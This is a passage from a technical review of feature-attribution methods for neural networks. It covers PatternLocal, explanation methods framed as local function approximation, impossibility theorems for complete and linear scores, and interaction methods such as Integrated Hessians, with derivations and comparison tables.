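Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three variables, x = (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d), in which s₁, s₂ and d are independent and the label is the sign of the product s₁·s₂. The third variable is a suppressor. A model can recover the product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose gradient is

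w = (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂)

For s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2 this is (2, 1, −1), so the gradient gives the suppressor as much weight as the second variable. The weights always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with ỹ equals this sum times the variance of d, so it is also zero, and PatternLocal returns a multiple of (2, 1, 0).

The derivation has a gap because Gjølbye and colleagues state it for any neighbourhood that weights examples by distance alone, but use the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood of that kind, the features vary about equally in all directions and are almost uncorrelated. The covariance with ỹ is then proportional to w, so the suppressor again gets a nonzero score. The neighbourhood must therefore be narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold and wide enough to contain the correlation that identifies the suppressor. In their simulation,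 the score of x₃ did fall almost to zero.

The example also shows a limit of the statistical association property. x₁ alone gives no information about the label, because s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever s₁ is, and the same holds for x₂. Taken literally, the property would therefore allow none of the three variables a non-zero score, including the two that together determine the label. Wilming and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2021 and left the definition for non-linear problems to future work.

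On XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which a known shape determines the class, PatternLocal was clearly better than the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. When the shapes could move and rotate and the background noise was correlated, it did no better than two edge-detection filters, which do not use the network. In a further experiment, the gap between LIME and PatternLocal widened as Gjølbye and colleagues replaced independent noise with correlated noise, which supports the claim that suppressors explain PatternLocal's advantage. The comparison was not entirely even, because they tuned each method's settings against the correct answers, and PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. Users can't tune this way on real data, where the correct answers are unknown.

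The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the importance in a map would have to move to match the lesions (transport distance) and what share of it lay outside them (misplaced share). Lower is better for both. They repeated the measurements using only regions that scored above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Misplaced share, all regions | Distance, above 0.9 | Misplaced share, above 0.9 |
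|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

Over all regions, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than the gradient methods. Among regions above the threshold, it had the shortest distance, but Integrated Gradients put a smaller share of its importance in the wrong place. The Integrated Gradients results varied greatly from scan to scan, however. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the thresholded comparison more realistic because people tend to look only at the most important regions, but the results do not support their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both datasets.

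PatternLocal also needs training examples that resemble the input and line up with it, so that a given pixel represents roughly the same thing in each. Brain scans taken from a standard angle meet this condition, but ordinary photographs generally do not, because an object such as a dog may appear anywhere in the frame.

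## Eight methods described as local approximations of a function

On the two-variable linear model, the gradient returned the weights, (1, −1), while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all returned the weights multiplied by the input, (2.5, −2). Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, account for this difference with a definition that covers both groups. They describe each of eight well-known methods as fitting a simple function to the network near one input and reporting the fitted weights as the explanation. LIME does this explicitly and the others implicitly. The methods differ in which altered inputs count as near and in how they measure the fit.

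### The definition and the eight methods

Han and colleagues call the common procedure local function approximation. It needs a neighbourhood distribution Z, from which one draws random noise ξ to alter the input x. It also needs a class G of interpretable models, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly a model g from that class matches the network f on the altered input. The explanation is the model with the lowest expected loss:

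g* = argmin over g ∈ G of E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

A valid loss has an expected value of zero if and only if g and f agree on every altered input that Z can produce. All eight methods use the class of linear models g(z) = w·z as G, and the weights w form the explanation map.

| Method | Altered input | Noise ξ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | x + ξ | Normal, standard deviation σ | Gradient matching |
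| Gradient | x + ξ | Normal, with σ shrinking to 0 | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | x + ξ | Normal, standard deviation σ | Squared error |
| Integrated Gradients | ξ · x | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | ξ · x | Uniform between a and 1, with a rising to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | x ⊙ ξ | Zeros and ones, favouring masks that change x little | Squared error |
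| KernelSHAP | x ⊙ ξ | Zeros and ones, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x ⊙ ξ | Zeros and a single one | Squared error |

Squared error compares the outputs of f and g. Gradient matching compares their slopes and therefore determines g only up to a constant. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to continuous features instead of deleting patches. KernelSHAP computes Shapley values by regression. It gives each mask that keeps k of the n features the weight

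(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of such masks. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the fit must be exact for the empty mask and for the full input, which makes the scores complete.

### Deriving SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

The derivation for SmoothGrad takes three steps. A linear model has the same slope w everywhere, so with m noisy copies of the input the average gradient-matching loss is

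L(w) = (1/m) Σₖ ‖∇f(x + ξₖ) − w‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

−(2/m) Σₖ [∇f(x + ξₖ) − w] = 0

Solving for w gives

w = (1/m) Σₖ ∇f(x + ξₖ)

This is the SmoothGrad formula. As σ shrinks to zero, all the copies converge on x and the average becomes the plain gradient.

Minimizing squared error gives the same weights when the number of copies is large. By Stein's lemma, a standard result about the normal distribution, E[f(x + ξ)·ξ] = σ²·E[∇f(x + ξ)]. C-LIME and SmoothGrad therefore agree in expectation, because a regression on the outputs for noisy inputs recovers the average slope without computing any slopes.

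For Integrated Gradients the noise multiplies the input. The altered input has entries ξᵢxᵢ, so by the chain rule the slope of the output with respect to ξᵢ is xᵢ times the slope with respect to the feature. The surrogate takes ξ as its input, g(ξ) = w·ξ, and its slope is again w. The best fit is therefore

wᵢ = xᵢ · E[∂f/∂xᵢ at the altered input]

If all the features share one random factor between 0 and 1, this average is taken along the straight line from a zero baseline to x, and the result is Integrated Gradients. The factor must be shared, although Han and colleagues write ξ as a vector in their proof and do not say that its entries must be equal. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where the output is 1, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1 and 0, which add up to the output, while independent factors would give 5/6 and 1/2, which add up to 4/3.

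The derivation also explains the conflicting scores for the one-variable credit example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. SmoothGrad fits its line to points near the input, which nearly always fall on the flat part of the curve, while Integrated Gradients also fits the rising part.

Occlusion fits the definition less well. Its surrogate approximates the drop in output when one feature is removed, f(x) − f(x∖{i}), rather than the output itself. The surrogate has one weight for each of the n drops, so it always fits perfectly, and calling it an approximation adds nothing to the occlusion formula.

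Han and colleagues exclude DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that propagates differences from a baseline. Methods that rewrite the backward pass can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, which no approximation of the function could do. The exclusion of LRP does not hold for networks whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs, because its basic rule then gives the same scores as gradient times input.

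### Which methods recover a linear model

If f is linear, a linear surrogate can match it perfectly. Han and colleagues turn this into a guiding principle that when f belongs to the interpretable class G, some setting of a method's noise should make the method return f.

On continuous data, the three methods with additive noise (SmoothGrad, the gradient and C-LIME) satisfy the principle and return w, while the five with multiplicative noise return w ⊙ x. This is the same split as in the two-variable model, between scores that describe the function and gradient-times-input scores. None of the eight can return (0.5, 0), the attribution that leaves out the distractor, because the user chooses the noise and nothing in the procedure depends on how the features vary together in real data.

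The five methods fail because their losses compare the network at the altered input with the surrogate at ξ. Evaluating both at the altered input removes the factor xᵢ from Integrated Gradients, which leaves an average slope, and turns gradient times input into the gradient. The unmodified methods also violate the validity condition if it is read strictly, because zero loss does not imply that f and g agree on the same inputs. Han and colleagues say that fitting a model with binary inputs to a network with continuous ones, as LIME does, is not true function approximation. Their claim that all eight methods approximate f locally therefore holds only in a looser sense.

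It is also debatable whether returning w ⊙ x is a failure. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) considers a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The weights show that an extra euro adds more capital in the second investment. But if someone has put 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produces 105,000 of the final capital and the second only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the weights a local attribution and the products a global one, meaning relative to a baseline. The products violate the guiding principle because it is based on the assumption that the user wants to know the weights. With the proposed repair, Integrated Gradients would also no longer satisfy completeness.

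The repair may not be enough for methods that switch features on and off. If f(x) = sin(wx) and w·x = π, the output is 0 whether the feature is present or absent, so masking it cannot show that the function oscillates in between. Han and colleagues therefore recommend additive-noise methods or the repaired multiplicative ones for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary features. They find none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values, and suggest designing a new method by choosing a discrete noise distribution.

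The experiments used two datasets, one on life expectancy from the World Health Organization (2,938 observations, 20 features) and one on home equity credit (9,871 observations, 24 features), and explained 100 test points per model. On a linear regression, SmoothGrad and the gradient returned the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input returned the weights times the input. The algebra guarantees this result, so it mostly confirms that the software works. The same two groups appeared on a neural network with three hidden layers, which is more informative because the algebra for linear models no longer applies there.

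In a further experiment, Han and colleagues altered the k features that each method ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, altering these features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, the five multiplicative methods did best. When they added normally distributed noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. The better group therefore depended on the type of alteration, so a removal test cannot compare the two groups neutrally.

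### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood. They measure how far the network is from being interpretable by the worst error of the best single model:

d(f, G) = min over g of [max over inputs of ℓ(f, g)]

No matter how small the error of an explanation g* is in one neighbourhood of x, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d(f, G). The proof uses the straight line from x to the input where g* has its largest error as the second neighbourhood. That error is at least d(f, G) because even the best model in the class G has an error that large somewhere.

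In the credit example, with inputs between 0 and 2 and error measured as the absolute difference, the best straight line is ¼ + x/2. Its largest error is ¼, so d(f, G) = ¼. The gradient at x = 2 gives the flat line g(x) = 1, which matches f exactly from 1 to 2. If the neighbourhood extends to 0, this line's error reaches 1.

The theorem is weak because the second neighbourhood can reach as far from x as the proof requires. It is essentially the fact that no straight line fits a curve everywhere. It does not rank the methods or show that any of them fails near x. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. In practice, the theorem means that the best explanation is defined only for a specified neighbourhood, as the one that minimises the loss there. Han and colleagues also use this to explain why methods often disagree, but the theorem does not help decide which changes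 to the input matter to a particular user.

### What complete and linear scores cannot show

A user who knows the neighbourhood may still choose a method that cannot answer her question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, study a user who wants to know how the output responds when feature j changes by at most δ. She sees only the scores from an explanation method, and the method has two properties:

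- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where the baseline X may now vary over a whole distribution.
- **Linearity:** if f is a sum of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature receives the score it would have if its own function were the entire model.

Integrated Gradients satisfies both under mild smoothness conditions. The common form of SHAP, which fills in absent features from the baseline distribution, does too. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for the form that conditions on the observed features, but do not prove them.

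The theorem needs two further assumptions. The baseline must put some probability outside the interval from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, as a black image or a training set normally does. The model class must also be able to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with linear pieces outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

The credit example shows why these conditions are enough. An applicant has a repayment record of 2 years, the baseline is 0, and she wants to know whether half a year more would raise her score. Consider three models that behave as follows between 1.5 and 2.5 years:

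| Model | Output between 1.5 and 2.5 years | Output at 2 years | Effect of a longer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | x − 1 | 1 | Raises the output |
| Falling | 3 − x | 1 | Lowers the output |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | None |

If a straight line connects each curve to f(0) = 0, completeness requires the same score for all three models, f(2) − f(0) = 1, so the applicant cannot tell them apart by their scores. The flat model can also receive any score, depending on f(0). If f(0) is −5, 1 or 4, the score is 6, 0 or −3, although the model is unchanged near 2 years. Occlusion does not satisfy completeness in general, but in this example it computes the same difference and fails in the same way.

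The general proof follows the same steps. Linearity lets Bilodeau and colleagues work with a model that depends on one feature, and completeness sets that feature's score to f(x) − E[f(X)]. The model's behaviour near x determines f(x), but E[f(X)] also depends on its behaviour far from x. They can give the score any value by adjusting the model's slope there.

To state the consequence, they treat the user's conclusion as a statistical test between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly accepting the second, each for the least favourable model. For any test based only on the scores,

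specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If two models behave in opposite ways but have the same score, a test that uses only the score cannot distinguish them. Making it more likely to be right about one model makes it equally less likely to be right about the other, so on average over the two it does no better than a coin toss.

A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing a feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival.

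The result limits what one can infer from a score in the worst case. The Integrated Gradients scores are still correct in all three credit models, where a score of 1 describes how much the record adds compared with having none. The result does not apply to linear models, for which all the usual methods identify the behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient reliably distinguishes sensitive from insensitive features, while complete and linear methods still cannot.

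Later papers often describe the theorem inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem shows that the inference fails for methods that satisfy them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent even some simple functions with one group of correlated features. It contrasts these with the complex functions it attributes to Bilodeau and colleagues, whose counterexamples are as simple as the three curves above. It also credits them with only negative results, although they propose a remedy and prove that it works.

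### How often the inference fails in practice

A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks behave like the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues give a partial answer for the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They claim that a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope for at least a quarter of these models if the baseline average of Xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. Their calculation also requires a baseline with mean zero, which they do not state. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.9, the signs would disagree for only about 1 percent of the models. A baseline close to the input therefore removes most of the disagreement, as the proof would suggest.

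They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they took 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They ran the networks on these variations to find the correct answers to two questions. The first was whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, which matters to someone seeking a better decision. The second was whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters to someone looking for a shortcut such as a watermark on an X-ray. They then measured how well each method's scores predicted the answers.

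SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing. The image result provides little evidence about how people usually read heatmaps, because the experiment tested single pixels and people look at regions. The theorem also covers groups of features, but the experiment did not test them.

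Methods with a distant baseline can be expected to do poorly on both questions, because both concern small changes. In Han and colleagues' terms, Integrated Gradients approximates the network along the whole line from the baseline to the input, while the user asks about only a short interval next to the input. The experiment is still relevant because people use the scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work that uses SHAP or Integrated Gradients to decide which features to adjust for a fair outcome.

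### Naming the task first

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs the task concerns. To find out whether a longer record would raise her score, the applicant can enter 2.5 years and check the new score.

For the shortcut question, they prove how many runs suffice. Assume that the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and that a change of at least ε within the range δ counts as sensitive. Choose n values at random from the range and report sensitivity if the output changes at any of them. This test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive feature with probability

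1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This is because an output that has moved by ε can move back only over a distance of at least ε/L, so the change is visible across part of the range, not just at one point. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect a sensitive feature with 92 percent probability.

When features may act together, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels, such as those of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90 percent. The guarantee also depends on knowing L. If L is 100 instead of 1, the single-feature test needs about 575 runs to reach 90 percent. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that this approach may be inefficient, and they leave faster methods with similar guarantees as an open problem. But for one feature and a clearly stated change, direct evaluation takes little compute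 and makes the explanation map unnecessary.

### Where other classifications place the same methods

Local function approximation is one of several ways to sort explanation methods. Alber's 2019 work on software patterns concerns implementation, so it is natural to divide methods by what the code needs from the network. Ancona and colleagues look for a common gradient formula. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, start with what is being explained. Sarpong and Commey sort methods by five mathematical choices in their July 2026 survey, and Deng and colleagues sort them by original formula in their theoretical survey of August 2025. In the table below, a dash means that the scheme's main listing has no entry for the method.

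| Method | Implementation | Gradient formula | What is explained | Mathematical choice | Original formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Ordinary backpropagation | Slope alone (local) | Processing: salience map | – | Modified gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Ordinary backpropagation, repeated | – | Processing: salience map | – | Modified gradient |
| Gradient times input | Ordinary backpropagation | Input × slope | – | – | Gradient × input |
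| Integrated Gradients | Ordinary backpropagation, repeated | Change in input × average slope | Processing: salience map | Reference and path | Gradient × input |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | Input × slope averaged over one feature | Processing: salience map | Perturbation distribution | Perturbation |
| LIME | Outputs only | – | Processing: proxy model | Perturbation distribution | Local surrogate |
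| SHAP | Outputs only, in KernelSHAP | – | – | Value function | Perturbation |
| LRP, basic rule | Modified backpropagation | Input × modified slope | Processing: salience map | Conservation rule | Layer-wise backpropagation |
| Guided Backpropagation | Modified backpropagation | – | – | – | Modified gradient |

Classifying methods by implementation indicates how much computation they need and which models they work on. A method that needs only outputs works on any model, even one the user can reach only over the internet, but it may have to run the model thousands of times. A method that modifies the backward pass is fast but requires a rule for every type of layer. This classification puts LRP and gradient times input in different groups, although they return identical scores on ReLU networks.

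The gradient formula of Ancona and colleagues shows that identity. They write basic LRP as the input times a slope in which the ratio h(z)/z replaces the derivative of each non-linear step h. For a ReLU, the ratio equals the derivative. A sigmoid outputs ½ at z = 0, so the ratio grows without limit as z approaches zero, and a few features should receive enormous scores. Ancona and colleagues confirmed this in tests on handwritten digits. They also show that DeepLIFT uses the average slope of each non-linear step between baseline and input, so it often approximates Integrated Gradients in a single pass. The approximation breaks down in networks that multiply activations together. The gradient formula does not cover methods that fit a regression, so it does not show how closely these can match gradient methods, as C-LIME matches SmoothGrad.

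Gilpin and colleagues distinguish explanations of a network's processing, which concern why an input leads to an output, from explanations of its representations, which concern what information its layers contain. They put networks built to explain themselves in a third category. Of the methods in the table, all those they discuss explain processing, so these categories do not distinguish between them. Within processing, they separate proxy models such as LIME from salience maps, because one can run a proxy and measure how well it predicts the network's output. Han and colleagues undermine this distinction by showing that SmoothGrad's scores are also the weights of a proxy. In their experiments, LIME's scores were also closer to those of occlusion and Integrated Gradients than to SmoothGrad's.

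Sarpong and Commey classify methods by five choices: the value function (what a feature's absence means), the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. Readers can use these choices to predict which settings will change a method's scores. Someone reading a SHAP plot, for example, would know to ask how the software filled in absent features. This is the most useful scheme for reporting a result, and Sarpong and Commey turn it into a ten-item checklist. It is less useful for predicting whether two methods agree, since different choices can produce the same scores. On a linear model with a zero baseline, methods based on a path, a mask distribution or a value function all give w ⊙ x.

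Deng and colleagues use two sets of seven families. The set in the table groups methods by their original formulas. It puts the gradient and Guided Backpropagation in one family, even though Deng and colleagues cite a proof that Guided Backpropagation mainly reconstructs the input. The other set groups methods that can be rewritten in a common form, so one proof can cover a whole family. Neither set includes the framework of Han and colleagues, and the second also omits the gradient and SmoothGrad.

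Deng and colleagues suggest that a method compatible with more of the rewritten forms is more likely to be theoretically sound, though they add that this does not guarantee faithfulness in practice. Shapley values are compatible with five of the seven forms, the most of any method, and Integrated Gradients with four. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the scores from these two methods need not reveal anything about the effect of small changes to the input. The gradient does reveal the effect of sufficiently small changes, but it appears in none of the seven forms.

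## Predictions that depend on features acting together

All these classifications sort methods that return one number per feature. That format has no place to record an effect that two features have only in combination. The simplest case is a product,

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 when either is missing.

The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path from baseline to input. Its average is ½, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of ½, and by symmetry x₂ gets ½ too. Shapley values agree, since x₁ adds nothing if it switches first and 1 if it switches second. But both methods also return (½, ½) for the additive function (x₁ + x₂)/2, in which each feature does its work alone:

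| Features present | Product | Additive function |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | ½ |
| x₂ only | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the features are two drugs and the output is the predicted response, stopping one drug removes the whole response in the product model and half of it in the additive model. A doctor who sees only the map (½, ½) cannot tell which model she has. Occlusion separates the two, giving (1, 1) for the product and (½, ½) for the additive model. But it also gives (1, 1) for x₁ + x₂, which has no joint effect, so to tell the product from this sum she would have to notice that the product's scores add up to twice its output.

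An interaction explanation adds a score for each pair of features, positive when the two together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects and negative when they raise it by less. The most direct such score is the discrete second difference:

Δ₁₂ = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This gives 1 for the product and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for the additive function. With more than two features, one must also decide which of the others are present. The Shapley interaction index, from game theory, averages the second difference over every set S of other features:

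Iᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · Δᵢⱼ(S)

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) took a different route in *Explaining Explanations: Axiomatic Feature Interactions for Deep Networks*. The Integrated Gradients score of a feature is itself a function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time. The result Γᵢⱼ describes how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. For two different features,

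Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The name of the method, Integrated Hessians, comes from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. A feature also has a score with itself, which contains an extra term with the first derivative:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα dβ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² dα dβ

(The 2020 paper misprints the last derivative as ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.) The scores for one feature add up to its Integrated Gradients score, and all the scores together add up to f(x) − f(x′).

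For the product, the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ at any input is x₁x₂/2. This is again a product, so the second application splits it equally, and each feature receives ¼ at (1, 1). The same happens to the score of x₂. The formula confirms this, because the mixed second derivative is 1 and the average of αβ is ¼. The two approaches therefore divide the output of 1 differently:

| Method | x₁ by itself | x₂ by itself | Pair |
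|---|---|---|---|
| Second difference | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ + ¼ = ½ |

The second difference uses only the function's values at the four corners. It gives x₁ no credit by itself, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is at the baseline. Integrated Hessians follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both features increase together, so x₁ is never active alone. It divides the joint effect between the features, then divides each share again. For x₁³x₂, Integrated Gradients gives ¾ to x₁ and ¼ to x₂. Repeating the division gives 9/16 to x₁ by itself, 1/16 to x₂ by itself and only 3/8 to the pair.

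Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢᵢ as the main effect of a feature after its interactions have been subtracted. This interpretation fails for the product, where x₁ has no effect without x₂ but Γ₁₁ is still ¼. They prove only that Γᵢᵢ equals the full Integrated Gradients score when the feature doesn't interact with any other. Γ₁₂ still distinguishes the product from the additive function, because it is non-zero only for the product.

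The paper that introduced Integrated Hessians uses the example of a network that computes XOR, with output 1 if exactly one of two features is on. At (1, 1) the output is 0, as at the baseline, and Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions at both points. Integrated Hessians shows a negative interaction at (1, 1), which reveals that two positive effects have cancelled. The plain Hessian at (1, 1) does not detect this interaction because the trained network's output is flat there.

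### Networks with ReLUs

A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so any method that relies on them finds no interactions at all. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This function has the same four corner values as the product, so its second difference is also 1. The Integrated Hessians formula gives the pair a score of 0 and each feature by itself about 0.15, so the scores no longer add up to the output. This happens because all the function's curvature is at the kink where x₁ + x₂ = 1, which the formula leaves out.

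The remedy of Janizek and colleagues is to replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation, the softplus:

softplus(u) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βu))

(Janizek and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign, which would produce a mirror image of the ReLU.) A larger β gives a closer fit to the ReLU. The network needs no retraining, and they cite a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that outputs and first-order scores barely change. A smaller β also makes the integral easier to approximate. For a single layer with d features, Janizek and colleagues show that the number of steps needed for an error of ε is at most a multiple of dβ²/ε.

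But the first-order guarantee does not extend to the interaction score. In the ReLU example, Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) for every β, while Γ₁₂ is about 0.17 at β = 10 and about 0.06 at β = 1. Someone who smooths the network to save computation can therefore shrink its interaction scores to about a third without seeing any change in the ordinary explanation map. The limit of 0.17 is the right value, because applying Integrated Gradients twice to the original function gives the same result. The zero arises only because the derivation exchanges the order of differentiation and integration, which requires continuous second derivatives.

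### The number of pairs and higher orders

With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph form about 11 billion pairs and 570 trillion triples. Grouping the pixels into 30 patches still leaves 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on a five-layer network. Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods when there were few features, but it scaled better to many features because graphics processors can compute a Hessian in parallel. For 500 features and 1,000 inputs, they estimated that even a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours.

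Pairs may not be enough. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, apply Integrated Gradients three times to obtain a score for every triple, and their general theory contains Integrated Hessians as its second-order case. They tested it on

f(x) = 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

with 500 noisy samples, and report that the second- and third-order scores recovered the interactions in this formula. The evidence is a visual comparison for one function, and the fitted model was a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model without the kinks of a ReLU network.

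Repeated division also makes the scores harder to interpret as the order rises. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each of the 27 third-order scores is 1/27. Only six of them involve all three features, so the triple receives 2/9 of the total, even though the whole effect needs all three features. For the original product x₁x₂, the mixed scores add up to ½ at second order and ¾ at third order, although the model is the same. Butler and colleagues admit that the difference between scores such as a₁₁₂ and a₁₂₂ is hard to picture, and suggest adding them together for display.

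### Tests on functions with known interactions

An early test came from Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I Trust You More?*, which introduced a method called Mahé. It works like LIME but does not stop at a linear model. It trains a small neural network on the altered inputs and looks for features whose strong weights lead to the same hidden unit. It then adds a separate function for each group of features found this way:

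g(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σₖ gₖ(features in group k) + b

Tsang and colleagues used four functions of ten features. Each function added one interaction, 10x₁x₂, x₁x₂, exp(|x₁ + x₂|) or 10x₁x₂x₃, to the sum of the remaining features. They trained boosted trees, a plain neural network and a recurrent network on these functions, and checked at 20 random inputs per trial whether the top-ranked interaction was the true one. They report that only Mahé could both detect and fit the interactions across all three models. The test could not measure whether a method separates several overlapping interactions, because each function had only one.

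For a recurrent network trained to judge film reviews, adding interactions between features to the local approximation reduced its error from 0.101, with linear LIME, to 0.024. The linear model therefore missed some of the network's behavior near the sentences being explained.

Janizek and colleagues used harder functions. They drew 20 of the 45 possible pairs of ten features and built each label from a weighted sum of those pairs' interactions, all of one type, such as products or maxima. Then they replaced the interactions with noise in the order each method ranked them, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error grew. They claim in the main text that Integrated Hessians beat every existing method on every type of interaction, but they report in the appendix that the sampled Shapley interaction index did equally well.

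A second test, with five features and all ten pairs, compared the rankings of interactions with the true ones for each input. For products, the rank correlation was 0.991 for Integrated Hessians and 0.992 for the exact Shapley index, against 0.008 for the plain Hessian. For minima and maxima, it was only 0.313 and 0.271. Part of this shortfall may come from how interaction is defined. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the maximum is 3, but its second difference is 3 − 3 − 1 + 0 = −1, so a test that counts the whole value as interaction would penalise a method that computes the difference correctly.

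### How a feature acts in one prediction

A pair score can also be correct and still leave out what the reader wants to know. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares an OR function when both features are on with an AND function when only x₁ is on. A feature counts as on if it exceeds 0.5, and absent features vary uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Quantity | OR, both on | AND, only x₁ on |
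|---|---|---|
| Output for the input | 1 | 0 |
| Average output, only x₁ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average output, only x₂ known | 1 | 0 |
| Average output, neither known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Interaction of x₁ and x₂ | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The first-order score of x₁ and the pair score are the same in both columns, but x₁ is unnecessary in the OR case because x₂ already produces the output, while in the AND case x₂ prevents the output.

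Oh separates them by comparing three effects of a feature, averaged over rows of background data. The standalone effect a is the change from adding the feature to a background row. The in-context effect b is the change from adding it to the rest of the actual input, and c is the effect of the rest without it. The interaction is b − a. For x₁, both columns have a = 0.25 and b = 0, but c is 0.25 for OR and −0.25 for AND. Oh's rules label the feature redundant if the rest of the input replaces at least half of the lost effect, and gated otherwise. The remaining labels are inactive, standalone, amplified and reversed. In the product example, x₁ is amplified because a = 0 and b = 1.

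The tests used eight functions of eight features, including an additive function, x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅, an XOR, 10x₁x₂x₃ and a product that applies only when x₅ exceeds 0.5. Oh applied each explanation method to the true function, then to a random forest, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a neural network, all trained on 3,000 noisy samples. The table gives the average share of top-ranked feature pairs that truly interact. k-SII is a variant of the Shapley interaction index.

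| Model explained | Oh's method | k-SII |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 |
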